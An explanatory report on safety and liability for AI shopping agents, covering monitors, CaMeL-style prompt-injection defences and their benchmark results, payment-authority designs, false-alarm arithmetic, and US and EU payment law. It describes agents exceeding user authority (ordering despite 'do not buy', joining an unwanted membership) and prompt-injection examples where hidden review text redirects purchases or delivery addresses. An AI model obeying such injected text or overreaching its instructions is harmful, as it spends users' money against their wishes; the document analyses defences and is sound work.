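The monitor can't enforce "buy the best available offer" because it sees only the agent's steps. Suppose the agent visits the same three shops in two runs and buys the same pair for $147 each time, but in one run a fourth shop that it never visited sells the pair for $120. The monitor must treat both runs the same way because the steps are identical, even though the agent found the best offer in only one. A programmer could substitute a rule the monitor can enforce, such as "compare three shops before paying". That rule would encourage a reasonable search, but it wouldn't guarantee the best price.

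Hijacking raises a related problem, because showing that text on a page caused a payment requires knowing what the agent would have done in a different run, without that text. Schneider shows that a monitor can't exactly enforce a rule that one piece of information must not influence another. It can enforce a stricter rule that prevents the influence, but that rule will also block some harmless runs.

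Monitors can't enforce some safety properties either, because a monitor has to be able to prevent the violation. "Order suitable shoes by Friday" is a safety property, but halting the agent can't prevent it from missing the deadline. A monitor also can't make the shop deliver. In Schneider's example from electronic commerce, a monitor can stop a seller from doing anything except serve a customer who has paid, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing.

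Later researchers proved that monitors that can also suppress or insert actions can enforce some rules beyond safety properties. These abilities still wouldn't reveal the price at a shop the agent never visited.

### How CaMeL separates web text from payments

A monitor can stop a web page from steering a payment by taking away the agent's ability to pay once it has read the page. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a monitor of this type, which can withdraw chosen tools after the agent reads untrusted text. It might suit an agent that pays a known bill and then reads email. But a purchasing agent has to read shops' pages before it knows what to buy, so it would lose the payment tool before it could use it.

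CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, lets the agent use the text without letting the text choose the agent's next step. It builds on a design with two language models that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, the system works like this:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan for carrying it out, as a short computer program. It never sees the content of web pages.
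2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. When the plan needs a fact from a page, the interpreter gives the page to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a price.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything calculated from the value inherits the label.
4. Before each action, code checks the labels against a policy and allows or blocks the action. The system can also ask the user.

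In the earlier example, a hidden review contains instructions to buy a care kit and use a different delivery address. Only the quarantined model reads the review. The privileged model has already written the plan, which has no step for buying a care kit, and the review can't add one. If the plan takes the delivery address from the user's account, the review can't change that either.

The labels matter when the plan takes a value from untrusted text. Willison's original design protected the plan but not the values it used. In CaMeL's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and the assistant has to find Bob's address in meeting notes. Hostile text in the notes could substitute an attacker's address. CaMeL would label that address as untrusted, and a policy could require the user's approval before the assistant sends anything to it.

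Somebody still has to write sensible policies. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule forbidding a payment if either the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. An online shopper couldn't buy anything under that rule, because the price always comes from the shop. A shopping policy could instead accept the shop's price up to $150 and require the shop to be on the principal's list.

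A page could also cause the quarantined model to output false information about the shoes themselves. If the output lists a thin pair as having the best cushioning, the agent may buy that pair while staying within every payment limit.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, banking and travel. Willison quotes CaMeL's developers as saying that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests by other researchers support the claim about security but suggest that CaMeL leaves many tasks unfinished.

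*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of CaMeL, adapted to the benchmark's software, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded. If the attacks were independent, this would put the 95% upper bound on their success rate at about 0.5%, by the same calculation as for a clean purchasing test. But they reuse the same 35 goals, so they aren't independent, and an attacker who had studied CaMeL might do better. CaMeL also completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system, SecureClaw, completed 59 but let some attacks through.

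Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL without any attacks, and it completed 49 of the same 97 tasks. The software and models differed, so neither 29 nor 49 is a definitive score. Nikolaou and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, and 22 tasks failed with both CaMeL and their own extension of it because the plan didn't do what the user wanted. A stronger model would probably have completed some of those. Both systems blocked another 17 tasks on security grounds, and a better plan would help with those only if it avoided the forbidden step.

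On the banking tasks, which are the closest to shopping, CaMeL completed 6 of the 16, and both systems blocked another 6. A household that saw those results might well turn the policies off.

### Successors to CaMeL

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) give this kind of protection a firmer mathematical basis. They designed a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, and used Lean to prove that the language tracks those labels correctly. Any exception must appear explicitly in the program, where a reviewer can find it. An agent written in the language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

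Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning on the checks halved CaMeL's completion rate. So this loss isn't inevitable, at least on these tasks, but the two successful attacks show that a proof about labels doesn't guarantee a perfect score.

CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues tested, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It maps the paths the plan could take, and software called a model checker searches for a path that breaks a rule, such as one requiring the agent to always confirm the delivery date before it pays. If the model checker finds such a path, it outputs it, and the privileged model tries to repair the plan.

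Schneider's limits don't apply to CaMeLoT, because it examines all the plan's possible runs, not just the one in progress. It can check that every path that makes a payment then looks for the shop's confirmation, though the shop may still not send one. In a simulated security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven plans that the researchers had made unsafe, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. That gap was predictable, because the researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express. CaMeLoT can't check facts that don't exist until the plan runs, such as the final price of the shoes.

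Planning in advance is harder when an agent shops through a browser, because the plan has to allow for pop-up windows, sold-out sizes and unfamiliar page layouts. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer. One version's plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches on the AgentDojo benchmark. A shop that offers agents a standard checkout therefore makes this type of protection more practical.

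Another approach controls how data moves between the agent's tools. *Environment Steering* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo this reduced attack success by 23.7% on average and raised task completion by 12.7%, compared with no defence. A second benchmark is closer to an online shop because it puts the information the agent needs and the hostile instructions in the same document, just as a product page can contain both the price and a malicious review. The researchers couldn't separate good text from bad by its source alone, so they added rules about the content, and attack success fell by 40.9%. Such rules are easier to apply to a problem someone has seen before.

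### Letting the model propose but not pay

Some designs let the model read anything but don't let it spend money itself. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system from ChainIT, an identity and payments company. The agent can compare invoices and propose a payment, but it never gets unrestricted access to the bank account, and ordinary code makes the final decision.

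In one example, a finance director lets an agent pay approved cloud-service suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent receives a $3,800 invoice from one of these suppliers.

1. The agent proposes the payment. Software puts the details into a standard format and calculates their hash.
2. Ordinary code checks the proposal against the agent's limits, the company's current record of who may approve what, and recent evidence about the supplier.
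3. A ledger sets aside $3,800, so that a simultaneous order can't use the same part of the budget.
4. The system issues a credential that works once, for this payment only, and expires within seconds or minutes.
5. Software at the payment service recalculates the hash from the instruction it is about to send. If the two match, it uses up the credential and sends the payment.

If someone changes the supplier's bank account after step 2, the hashes won't match and the payment fails. A proposed $50,000 payment to a new supplier is outside the agent's limits, so the director and a second person must both approve that exact payment, and their approval doesn't raise the agent's limits for the next payment.

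The design also requires that if the connection is lost during a payment, the software must check whether the payment went through before trying again. That rule might have prevented Muse's double hotel booking.

*Provable Authority* reports no tests, and its five authors are all executives of ChainIT, so it is best read as a detailed proposal from a company that hopes to sell the result. Parts of the idea have some support elsewhere. ChatGPT Wallet already hides the real card number from the agent, and the eBay researchers' gateway enforced one-time use against a mock shop. Neither shows that ChainIT's full sequence would work reliably with several banks.

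Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't help if someone deceives an authorised person about an invoice, or if the evidence about a supplier is wrong. It also wouldn't recognise an unwanted purchase that fits the company's rules, as purchase (c) might.

### A second model as a monitor

A language model could compare the basket with the user's original request and flag a membership even if no rule mentions memberships. This type of monitor can cover far more situations than a list of limits because it assesses whether a purchase looks right, but it will sometimes be wrong.

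Meta uses a monitor called Sentinel with its Muse agent. According to Mint, Meta describes Sentinel as a distinct security layer, designed to work with a separate virtual machine and permission controls to stop unauthorised actions. Meta's announcement for Britain describes a separate agent, presumably Sentinel, that checks Muse's actions against the user's permissions.

The description comes from the company that makes both Muse and Sentinel, and it includes no error rates, so a user can't tell from it how many bad purchases Sentinel would stop or how many good ones it would interrupt. The reported problems with Muse can't be used to work this out either, because nobody has published a record of what Sentinel did in those cases.

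A system can combine ordinary code with a judging model. *ToolFence* makes its basic checks with code and uses a model to judge some of the remaining actions. It also lets a limited number of low-risk reads pass without review. In the shoe example, code would reject the $161 pair, and the model would only need to judge orders within the encoded limits.

### Behavioural fraud detection

Banks already use another kind of judging monitor, which learns from past payments to estimate how likely a new one is to be fraudulent. Ogunsusi, who works on credit and fraud risk at American Express, adapts this method to purchasing agents in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026).

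The system assesses each payment using the amount, the time of day and how the payment compares with the customer's earlier spending, along with information about the agent, such as its identity and spending limit. It then approves the payment, sends it for review or rejects it. Fixed rules reject payments outside the agent's permitted scope, and a learned score handles the uncertain cases.

Ogunsusi tested the system on about 1.3 million synthetic card transactions, with simulated agents and attacks added. The system detected every scope violation, but the simulation had already recorded each agent's scope in a form that software could check. The result therefore shows that the system could apply a known limit, but not that it could work out what a customer wanted.

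Compromised agents, which are legitimate agents that an attacker has manipulated or taken over, were much harder to detect because their credentials were still valid. The system automatically approved 27% of their transactions. An agent that exceeds what its user authorised may be even harder to detect, since its payments may look normal.

Unusual behaviour can also be innocent, like the four orders the bank flagged in Dentsu's trial. A customer who has just started using an agent will probably buy at new times and from new shops, and the software will need time to learn what is normal for them.

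### Why most alerts can be wrong

When unauthorised purchases are rare, a monitor can catch most of them and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 purchase in 1,000 is unauthorised, and the monitor flags 90% of unauthorised purchases and 2% of authorised ones. About 96% of its alerts would then be false alarms.

Out of a million purchases, 1,000 are bad and 999,000 are good. The monitor correctly flags 900 bad purchases and wrongly flags 19,980 good ones. The share of alerts that are correct is therefore

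900 ÷ (900 + 19,980) ≈ 4.3%.

More generally, if p is the share of purchases that are bad, d is the share of bad purchases that the monitor catches, and f is the share of good purchases it wrongly flags, then

share of alerts that are correct = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f).

When bad purchases are rare (p is small), most alarms are false. The table shows what happens per million purchases if the provider changes the monitor.

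| Monitor | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Catches 90%, with 2% false alarms** | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% |
| **Catches 100%, with 2% false alarms** | 1,000 | 19,980 | 4.8% |
| **Catches 90%, with 0.2% false alarms** | 900 | 1,998 | 31% |
| **Catches 90%, with 0.02% false alarms** | 900 | About 200 | 82% |

Perfect detection barely improves the share of correct alerts, while a tenfold cut in false alarms raises it to nearly a third. A provider can also raise this share by choosing which purchases to review. Suppose all the bad purchases involve paid memberships, which appear in 2% of checkouts. Ordinary code could send only those 20,000 purchases to the monitor. The monitor would still catch 900 of the 1,000 bad ones, but it would wrongly flag only 2% of the other 19,000, or 380. About 70% of its alerts would then be correct. However, this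 approach would miss any bad purchase that didn't involve a membership.

Ogunsusi's baseline tests show the same effect on synthetic card fraud. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, classified about 94% of all transactions correctly, but only 7% of the payments it flagged were fraudulent. Overall accuracy is a poor way to choose a monitor because fraud made up only about 0.6% of the data, so a program that approved everything would have been right more than 99% of the time. With XGBoost, the best overall method, about two-thirds of alerts were correct.

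A monitor can be useful even if few of its alerts are correct. With the original figures, a household that makes 200 purchases a year would get about four false alerts a year and a correct one every five or six years. If the attention needed to answer a question is worth about $1 to the user, an alert that is correct 4.3% of the time is worth raising when the bad purchase would cost more than about $23. That would include non-returnable $147 shoes, but not a one-time $5 charge.

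Users may stop reading the questions after enough false alerts. Automatically refusing every flagged purchase would avoid that problem, but it would block nearly 20,000 good orders to stop 900 bad ones.

### Delay and privacy

Checking a number against a limit takes almost no time. A second model takes longer because it has to read the order, and a person may not answer for hours. Ogunsusi didn't measure how long the fraud system would take to decide in a live payment network.

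Even a simple check can cause a delay if it needs current information from another company. *Provable Authority* allows low-risk payments to rely on a recent copy of the record that shows whether someone has withdrawn the agent's permission. High-risk payments, such as those to a new payee, require a live check. If a user withdraws the agent's permission, a low-risk payment may therefore still go through before the copy expires.

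Monitors that judge purchases also need a lot of personal information. A bank needs a customer's usual spending history to notice an unusual purchase. A model that compares an order with the user's words needs the conversation, which might mention an illness or a surprise present. CaMeL could partly remedy this because its quarantined model does a simpler job and could run on the user's own device. The company that supplies the privileged model would then see the request but not the private documents that the agent reads.

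*Provable Authority* limits what the other parties learn. A supplier might learn that a payment is on hold for review, but not why. The provider would still need to keep a record of the reason in case the customer challenged the decision.

### When the agent and the monitor make the same mistake

If the monitor misses 10% of bad purchases and its mistakes are independent of the agent's, it will let through 100 of the 1,000 in the example. But two language models with similar training may not make independent mistakes. Suppose the monitor makes the same error that caused half of the bad purchases, and so misses all 500 of those. If it catches 90% of the rest, it will let through 550 in total. The share of its alerts that are correct will also fall to about 2%.

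Willison objects more generally to using AI to protect AI from attack. He argues that a filter that stops 99% of attacks is inadequate because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. This objection is strong for hijacking, where someone can keep trying until an attempt works, but weaker for ordinary overreach, because the agent isn't usually trying to evade the monitor. A monitor that catches half of the unwanted memberships would still spare many customers the fee.

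The monitor is less likely to share the agent's mistakes if the provider uses a different model for it and tests it on errors the agent has made. The monitor also needs the user's original instruction and the shop's full terms, because the agent might summarise the membership in purchase (c) only as "member delivery".

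## Records, disputes and who bears the loss

Suppose a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders it anyway. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) uses this invented case to explain why accurate records may not settle a dispute. The shop has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be correct, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

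An order can go through even after the user has told the agent "do not buy it". The user may have given the agent general permission to shop weeks earlier, and that permission lets it present a valid access token at the checkout. The shop accepts the token but does not receive the instruction, which stays with the agent's provider.

### What a joined record needs

Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, lists five requirements for connecting the records and writes that AP2 meets some of them. The table compares his list with what version 0.2 of AP2 provides.

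| What Luitel requires | What AP2 supplies | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| **A verifiable link between the user's account, the agent and the task** | A signed open mandate containing the agent's key | Which model was using the key |
| **Limits specific to the task** | The constraints in the open mandate | Wishes with no standard constraint, such as "no subscription" |
| **A link between the companies' records** | Hashes that connect the mandates, the checkout and the receipts | Steps that never reach a checkout, such as searches |
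| **A check before each action** | Checks by the shop and the payment companies before the money moves | Checks on what the agent does earlier |
| **Records that reveal later changes** | Signatures on the mandates, checkout and receipts | How long each company must keep its records, and how others can obtain them |

AP2 could have prevented the shirt purchase. A user who wants only a search signs no mandate, so a shop that requires one would refuse the order. But if the agent can use a saved card at a shop that doesn't require a mandate, the order will still go through.

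Luitel suggests connecting the records with a random reference that every company stores with its part of the job. The reference gives the agent no authority, so the provider must bind it to the approved limits in a signed record. The reference should also expire quickly, because companies could otherwise use it to track someone from one service to another.

The provider would keep the user's original words as well as the limits it made from them. An investigator could then see that the provider left out "no subscription" when it set the limits for purchase (c), the $145 shoes with a renewing membership.

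### Whether shops publish enough to settle a dispute

Linked records are less useful if the shop never stated its terms clearly. *Get In, Decide, Prove*, the study that found about one home page in five unreadable to its agents, also tested whether merchants publish enough information to show whether an offer meets a buyer's requirements.

The researchers examined an airline, a resort, a hotel and a subscription service that ships hardware. For each, they wrote one set of requirements with seven parts, including the exact item, the total price against a fixed budget and the cancellation terms. A requirement was "determinate" if the merchant's pages showed whether the offer met it, even if it did not. For example, a requirement about refunds is determinate if the merchant clearly states that it gives none, although that may rule out the purchase.

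None of the four merchants settled all seven requirements.

| Merchant | Requirements settled | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| **Airline** | 6 of 7 | One page promised cancellation without penalty within 24 hours, but another said part of the fare was not refundable |
| **Resort** | 6 of 7 | The nightly rate included a mandatory charge, but the page didn't mention tax |
| **Hotel** | 5 of 7 | A mandatory nightly fee appeared for the site's default dates but not for the buyer's dates; the cancellation terms would come only with the confirmation |
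| **Subscription service** | 3 of 7 | The price of the hardware, its delivery and the tax did not appear before the order process |

An agent could still have made a sound decision to reject the resort's offer without knowing the tax, because its cancellation rule was clear and broke one of the buyer's requirements. Accepting an offer is harder because every requirement has to be met.

The researchers then used software with fixed rules to assess 330 merchants, nearly all of them retailers. When it read the pages without a full browser, it could determine the total price at only 18. It failed 178 merchants on this test, 137 because of tax and 41 because of shipping, and the results for the other 134 were inconclusive.

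These results are preliminary. An AI model that audited 192 of the software's verdicts on terms agreed with only 62% of them, and the mistakes mostly made merchants look worse than they were. An AI assistant also helped write the rules for the four detailed assessments and then judged the results. The study doesn't show that unclear terms cause more disputes. Its authors all work for Evolutionairy AI, and a commercial partner of the company runs a shopping agent and supplied most of the 330 merchants. Still, the basic result will seem plausible to anyone who has seen a price rise at the last step of a checkout.

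The agent may therefore have to start the checkout before it can tell whether a pair of running shoes costs less than $150 delivered. If the user later disputes the purchase, the value of the evidence will depend on who produced it. The study grades several kinds of record, and the table applies those grades to purchase (c).

| Record | What it can support | Use in a dispute over purchase (c) |
|---|---|---|
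| **The agent's own record of the page** | That the agent reported reading certain terms | Weak, because the provider has an interest in the outcome |
| **A checkout signed by the shop** | That the shop committed itself to those terms | Strong, if the checkout includes the renewal terms |
| **A copy of the page made by an independent witness** | That the shop displayed those terms at a certain time | Could show whether the shop disclosed the membership |
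| **The payment processor's record** | The amount, seller, time and payment status | Confirms the $145 charge, but not what the user wanted |
| **The carrier's scan** | That a parcel reached a certain point at a certain time | Shows that a parcel arrived, but not what was in it |

At all four merchants, the only record of the terms before the agent committed to a purchase was the agent's own. A completed purchase might produce better evidence, but the researchers stopped before checkout.

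### Whether the purchase binds the user

Even with complete records, a court would have to decide whether the user is bound by what the agent bought. For human agents, American courts often consult the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the common law. It describes several ways in which an agent's act can bind the principal:

- **Actual authority:** the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act.
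- **Apparent authority:** someone dealing with the agent reasonably believes it has authority, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did.
- **Ratification:** the principal accepts the act afterwards.

Actual authority can leave an agent room for judgement. *The Next AI Frontier*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the example of a standing instruction to place a regular grocery order every Sunday, which lets the agent settle some details itself.

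If a human assistant had made purchase (c), the assistant would have had no actual authority to join the membership scheme, because the principal had said "no subscription". But the shop never received that instruction. It received signed permission to sell the shoes, so it could argue that the assistant appeared to have authority to accept its usual terms. That argument would be much weaker if the shop had designed the page to sign shopping assistants up for memberships without their noticing, because it could hardly claim to have believed that the buyer wanted one.

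The principal might also ratify the purchase by continuing to use the free deliveries after learning about the membership. Someone who doesn't know the important facts generally can't ratify a transaction, so wearing the shoes before discovering the membership shouldn't be enough. A principal also can't normally ratify only the good part of a single deal, so if the discount depended on the membership, the principal may have to accept both or neither.

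Agency law doesn't fit software easily. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, because only a person or an organisation can legally be an agent. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that courts have not yet applied the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems.

If the software is only the user's tool, the order is the user's own act, much as if they had clicked the button themselves. Their private instructions to the tool would then matter little to a shop that didn't know about them. This is harsh in the shirt case, because the user gave a clear instruction.

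A court could instead treat the company that provides the software as the user's agent. Because a company is a legal person, it can owe the user an agent's duty to act only within its actual authority. The user might still have to pay the shop but could then claim the money from the provider. That claim would depend on the terms of service, in which the provider may deny being anyone's agent.

### What the law on electronic agents settles

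The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which American lawmakers drafted in the 1990s, deals with part of this question. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. Under Minnesota's version, Minnesota Statutes' *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

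A user therefore can't get out of a purchase just because nobody looked at it. But the Act provides only that a contract *may* arise in this way, and it leaves the terms to other law. It doesn't cover cases where the user told the agent not to buy.

The Act's drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. They were thinking of software that follows preset rules, such as a car maker's program that orders parts when stocks run low. They also foresaw programs that learn and devise their own instructions, and expected courts to interpret the Act to fit them.

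The Act also sometimes lets a person undo a transaction if they made an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and the system gave them no chance to correct it. They must notify the other side promptly and must not have benefited from the purchase. This would help a shopper who typed 11 instead of 1 into an automatic checkout, but it's unclear whether it helps when the shopper's own agent made the mistake.

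### When a charge counts as unauthorised

Payment law is separate from contract law, so a user who owes a shop money under a contract may still be able to challenge the charge with their bank. In the United States, Regulation Z covers credit cards, while Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes both with official commentary.

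Under Regulation Z, as set out in CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a charge is unauthorised if it meets three conditions:

- someone other than the cardholder used the card;
- that person had no actual, implied or apparent authority to do so;
- the cardholder received no benefit.

The cardholder is liable for at most $50 of such a charge. If a stranger ordered the goods online using only the details printed on the card, the cardholder owes nothing.

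Cardholders have much less protection when they give their card to a relative or colleague. If that person exceeds the authority given, the cardholder must pay, unless they had already told the card issuer that the person could no longer use the card. Regulation E has almost the same rule in the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*.

Neither rule mentions AI. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so the software is unlikely to count as one. If the software is the user's tool, no one else made the payment, so the charge is not unauthorised. If the provider made the payment, the rule on exceeding authority applies, because the user had trusted the provider with the card. Either way, a user whose agent overreaches will probably have to pay.

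The shirt buyer has a slightly better case, because they can argue that they gave no authority to buy anything in that task. However, the shop could point to the general permission the buyer had given earlier. Rogers (2004), a federal appeals judge, describes a dispute over a company's American Express card in which both sides agreed that an employee had no actual or implied authority to use the card. The cardholder could still lose protection against her charges if she had apparent authority, according to the copy of the opinion at FindLaw. State law determines whether apparent authority exists.

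A user whose agent was hijacked is in a stronger position. Under the commentary on Regulation Z, a transaction is unauthorised if a person "otherwise initiated" it through fraud, even without obtaining the card. That wording could cover an attacker who hides instructions in a product review and has the goods sent to their own address. The matching comment in Regulation E mentions only a person who *obtained* the card or other means of access through fraud. A prompt injection attacker does not need to do that, so a debit card user would have to rely on the more general definition of an unauthorised transfer.

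When an order goes wrong through a simple mistake, the user's rights may depend on who made it. CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* allows a credit card holder to dispute a charge for goods that the shop did not deliver as agreed, such as when it sends two pairs after receiving an order for one. But if the agent ordered two pairs by mistake, the shop sent what was ordered.

| Cause | Credit card, under Regulation Z | Debit card, under Regulation E |
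|---|---|---|
| **The agent overreaches** | The user probably pays | The user probably pays |
| **The agent makes a plain error** | The user probably pays, unless the shop refunds the purchase | The same |
| **The shop delivers the wrong goods or quantity** | The user can dispute the charge as a billing error | The user may have to rely on the contract with the shop |
| **An outsider hijacks the agent** | The user has a good argument that the charge is unauthorised | The user has an argument, but the commentary supports it less directly |

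This table gives one interpretation of rules written for people, and a court or regulator could interpret them differently. A regulator could remove much of the doubt by adding a comment on software agents.

### How a dispute proceeds

To use the billing-error procedure, a credit card holder must write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. The issuer then has two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to resolve the dispute, and the cardholder can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime.

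The issuer must investigate before it rejects the claim. The CFPB suggests comparing the purchase with the customer's usual spending and checking where the goods went. These steps can reveal theft but, like fraud software, will often miss cases where the agent exceeded its authority. The issuer would learn more from the customer's original instruction to the agent.

An issuer that corrects the bill doesn't have to cancel what the customer may owe the shop. A user could therefore win the card dispute over purchase (c) and then receive a demand for the membership fees.

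If a shop won't resolve a complaint, Regulation Z also lets cardholders raise their contractual objections with the card issuer and withhold what they still owe for the purchase. This usually applies only if the purchase cost more than $50 and took place in the customer's home state or within 100 miles of their address. The $145 shoes would meet the price condition, while a $5 membership fee would not. It may be hard to say where an agent's online order took place.

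Davis Wright Tremaine put the usual maximum liability for unauthorised transactions at $500 for a debit card, compared with $50 for a credit card. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a bank can hold a consumer liable only if it made certain disclosures beforehand. If the transfer involved a card or other access device, the bank must also have provided a way to identify the customer.

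Business users may have even less protection. Regulation E covers only accounts used mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so it would not cover a coffee shop's account. Regulation Z limits a business's liability for unauthorised credit card use, but an organisation with ten or more employee cards from the same issuer can agree to different terms.

European law puts more emphasis on consent. Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017 use a similar test. The bank's record that somebody used the card or app does not necessarily prove consent, which could help the shirt buyer. But if a customer approved a monthly limit for an agent in the bank's own app, the bank could argue that the customer had consented to every payment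 within it, whatever they later told the agent.

### Chargebacks and voluntary promises

The card networks' own rules can protect customers more than the law requires. Visa and Mastercard, for example, promise cardholders "zero liability" for unauthorised transactions, subject to conditions. The issuer usually refunds the customer first. As Davis Wright Tremaine explain, it can then recover the money through a chargeback, which takes the payment back from the merchant's bank and ultimately from the merchant. The merchant can resist the chargeback with enough evidence that the customer authorised the payment.

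A signed mandate would be useful evidence for the merchant, even in purchase (c). Better evidence that covers only the encoded scope can therefore make it harder for a customer to recover money.

Merchants can also avoid chargebacks more cheaply by refusing agents altogether. Davis Wright Tremaine expect them to use their existing fraud controls to block agents until the industry has an accepted way to prove authorisation.

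American Express's promise to protect eligible customers from charges due to "AI agent error" goes further than a zero-liability rule. It appears to cover payments that the agent had valid credentials to make, the situation in which Regulation Z protects customers least. The extent of the protection depends heavily on how American Express defines an error. If an agent joins a membership scheme to meet a delivery deadline, a narrow definition could exclude the charge because joining may have helped the agent complete its task.

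Walmart instead forbids agents to act beyond the buyer's intent. This rule may give Walmart a reason to remove an agent that repeatedly breaks it, but it does not by itself commit Walmart to refunding the customer.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) on 21 July 2026. The bill, S. 5051, proposes federal rules for agents that act on users' behalf. It went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and imposes no duties unless Congress passes it.

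The bill's official purpose is to promote competition and make it easier for consumers to switch between online services. According to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, the June draft would require platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers to give independent agents access, so users could choose their own agent instead of the platform's. This would matter to a customer whose preferred agent can't buy from Amazon.

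In return, an agent with access to a user's email, shopping accounts and credit cards would have to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", according to a summary from Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026). A fiduciary must put the interests of the person they serve first. A purchasing agent that preferred shops paying its provider a commission might fail that standard even if it stayed within the user's budget. The draft also proposed a register of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission, according to a statement from Warner's office (2026).

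Luitel writes that the introduced bill would require an agent's authority to be transparent, documented, limited and revocable, and would generally require the agent to keep real-time records of what it did for the user. These duties could have produced a useful record in the shirt case. However, the bill doesn't expressly require the provider, shop and payment service to link their records, so the original problem could remain.

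### NIST's work on agent identity

The bill would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement and technology standards, to identify or develop ways of verifying that a user gave an agent authority and of keeping records that others can audit.

In February 2026, NIST published a draft concept paper on how an agent can prove its authority and link it to a person. Luitel reports that NIST was reviewing comments on the draft in August.

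The first stage of NIST's project covers agents that work inside an organisation, where one body can control both the agents and the systems they use. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, although NIST says it may deal with public-facing or individual agents later. A company's procurement agent could therefore benefit before a household's shopping agent. But the procurement agent still has to buy from outside suppliers, and the first stage doesn't settle how a supplier should verify it.

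### Who should pay

Deciding who pays for bad purchases also affects who tries to prevent them. Let p be the chance that a purchase is bad, d the share of bad purchases that a check would stop, L the loss from each one, and c the cost of the check. The check is worth running if

p × d × L > c.

Suppose 1 purchase in 1,000 includes an unwanted membership that costs $60 before the user notices it, and an automatic check would stop 90% of them. The check saves an average of

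0.001 × 0.9 × $60 = $0.054,

or about 5 cents per purchase. If it costs the provider 1 cent, it is clearly worthwhile. But when users bear the loss, the provider pays the cent and the users save the 5 cents. The provider might still run the check to keep its customers, though many customers won't notice a small fee or know which company could have prevented it.

Users could review every order, but if each review takes $1 worth of their time, it costs almost twenty times as much as it saves on average. This is a strong reason not to make users responsible for every mistake, especially when the product is meant to work without their supervision.

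There is also a good argument for making users bear some of the loss. Only they know what they want, and they have little reason to state it carefully if somebody else always pays. They could also order something, change their mind and blame the agent. Making users liable up to a small limit, like the $50 that Regulation Z sets for unauthorised credit card use, would discourage careless instructions. But most unwanted memberships cost less than that, so users would pay for them in full.

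The provider is usually better placed to prevent overreach. It can see the conversation, chooses the model and designs the approval screen. It can also spread the cost of rare mistakes over millions of purchases. If it had to pay for those mistakes, it would have a reason to test how its agent handles membership offers and to keep good records.

But a provider that bears every loss may ask for approval too often, or refuse harmless purchases such as (d), the suitable pair from an unlisted shop. A large company could absorb the refunds, while a start-up might need insurance before it could offer an agent. That could leave users with fewer agents to choose from, although Warner's bill is meant to give them more.

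Merchants can't know about an instruction that nobody sent them. Making them pay for every unauthorised purchase would punish honest shops for other companies' mistakes and give them another reason to block agents. But merchants do control how they describe their offers, and they could label renewing charges in a form that software can read at very little cost per order. It would be reasonable to make a shop refund a membership that it had disguised as a delivery option.

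The fairest arrangement would probably divide the loss according to which step failed:

- **The limits did not match the instruction.** The provider pays, unless the user clearly saw and accepted the difference.
- **The order broke the signed limits.** The company that should have refused it pays. This would be the shop for the wrong items and the credential provider for an excessive amount.
- **The shop hid or misstated a term.** The shop pays.
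- **An outsider hijacked the agent.** The provider refunds the user and can try to recover the money from the attacker.
- **The purchase matched what the user approved.** The user pays, even if they later regret it.

Under these rules, the provider would normally pay for the membership in purchase (c), because it left out the words "no subscription" when it turned the instruction into limits. If the shop had also disguised the membership, the two companies could share the cost. The user shouldn't have to wait while they argue.

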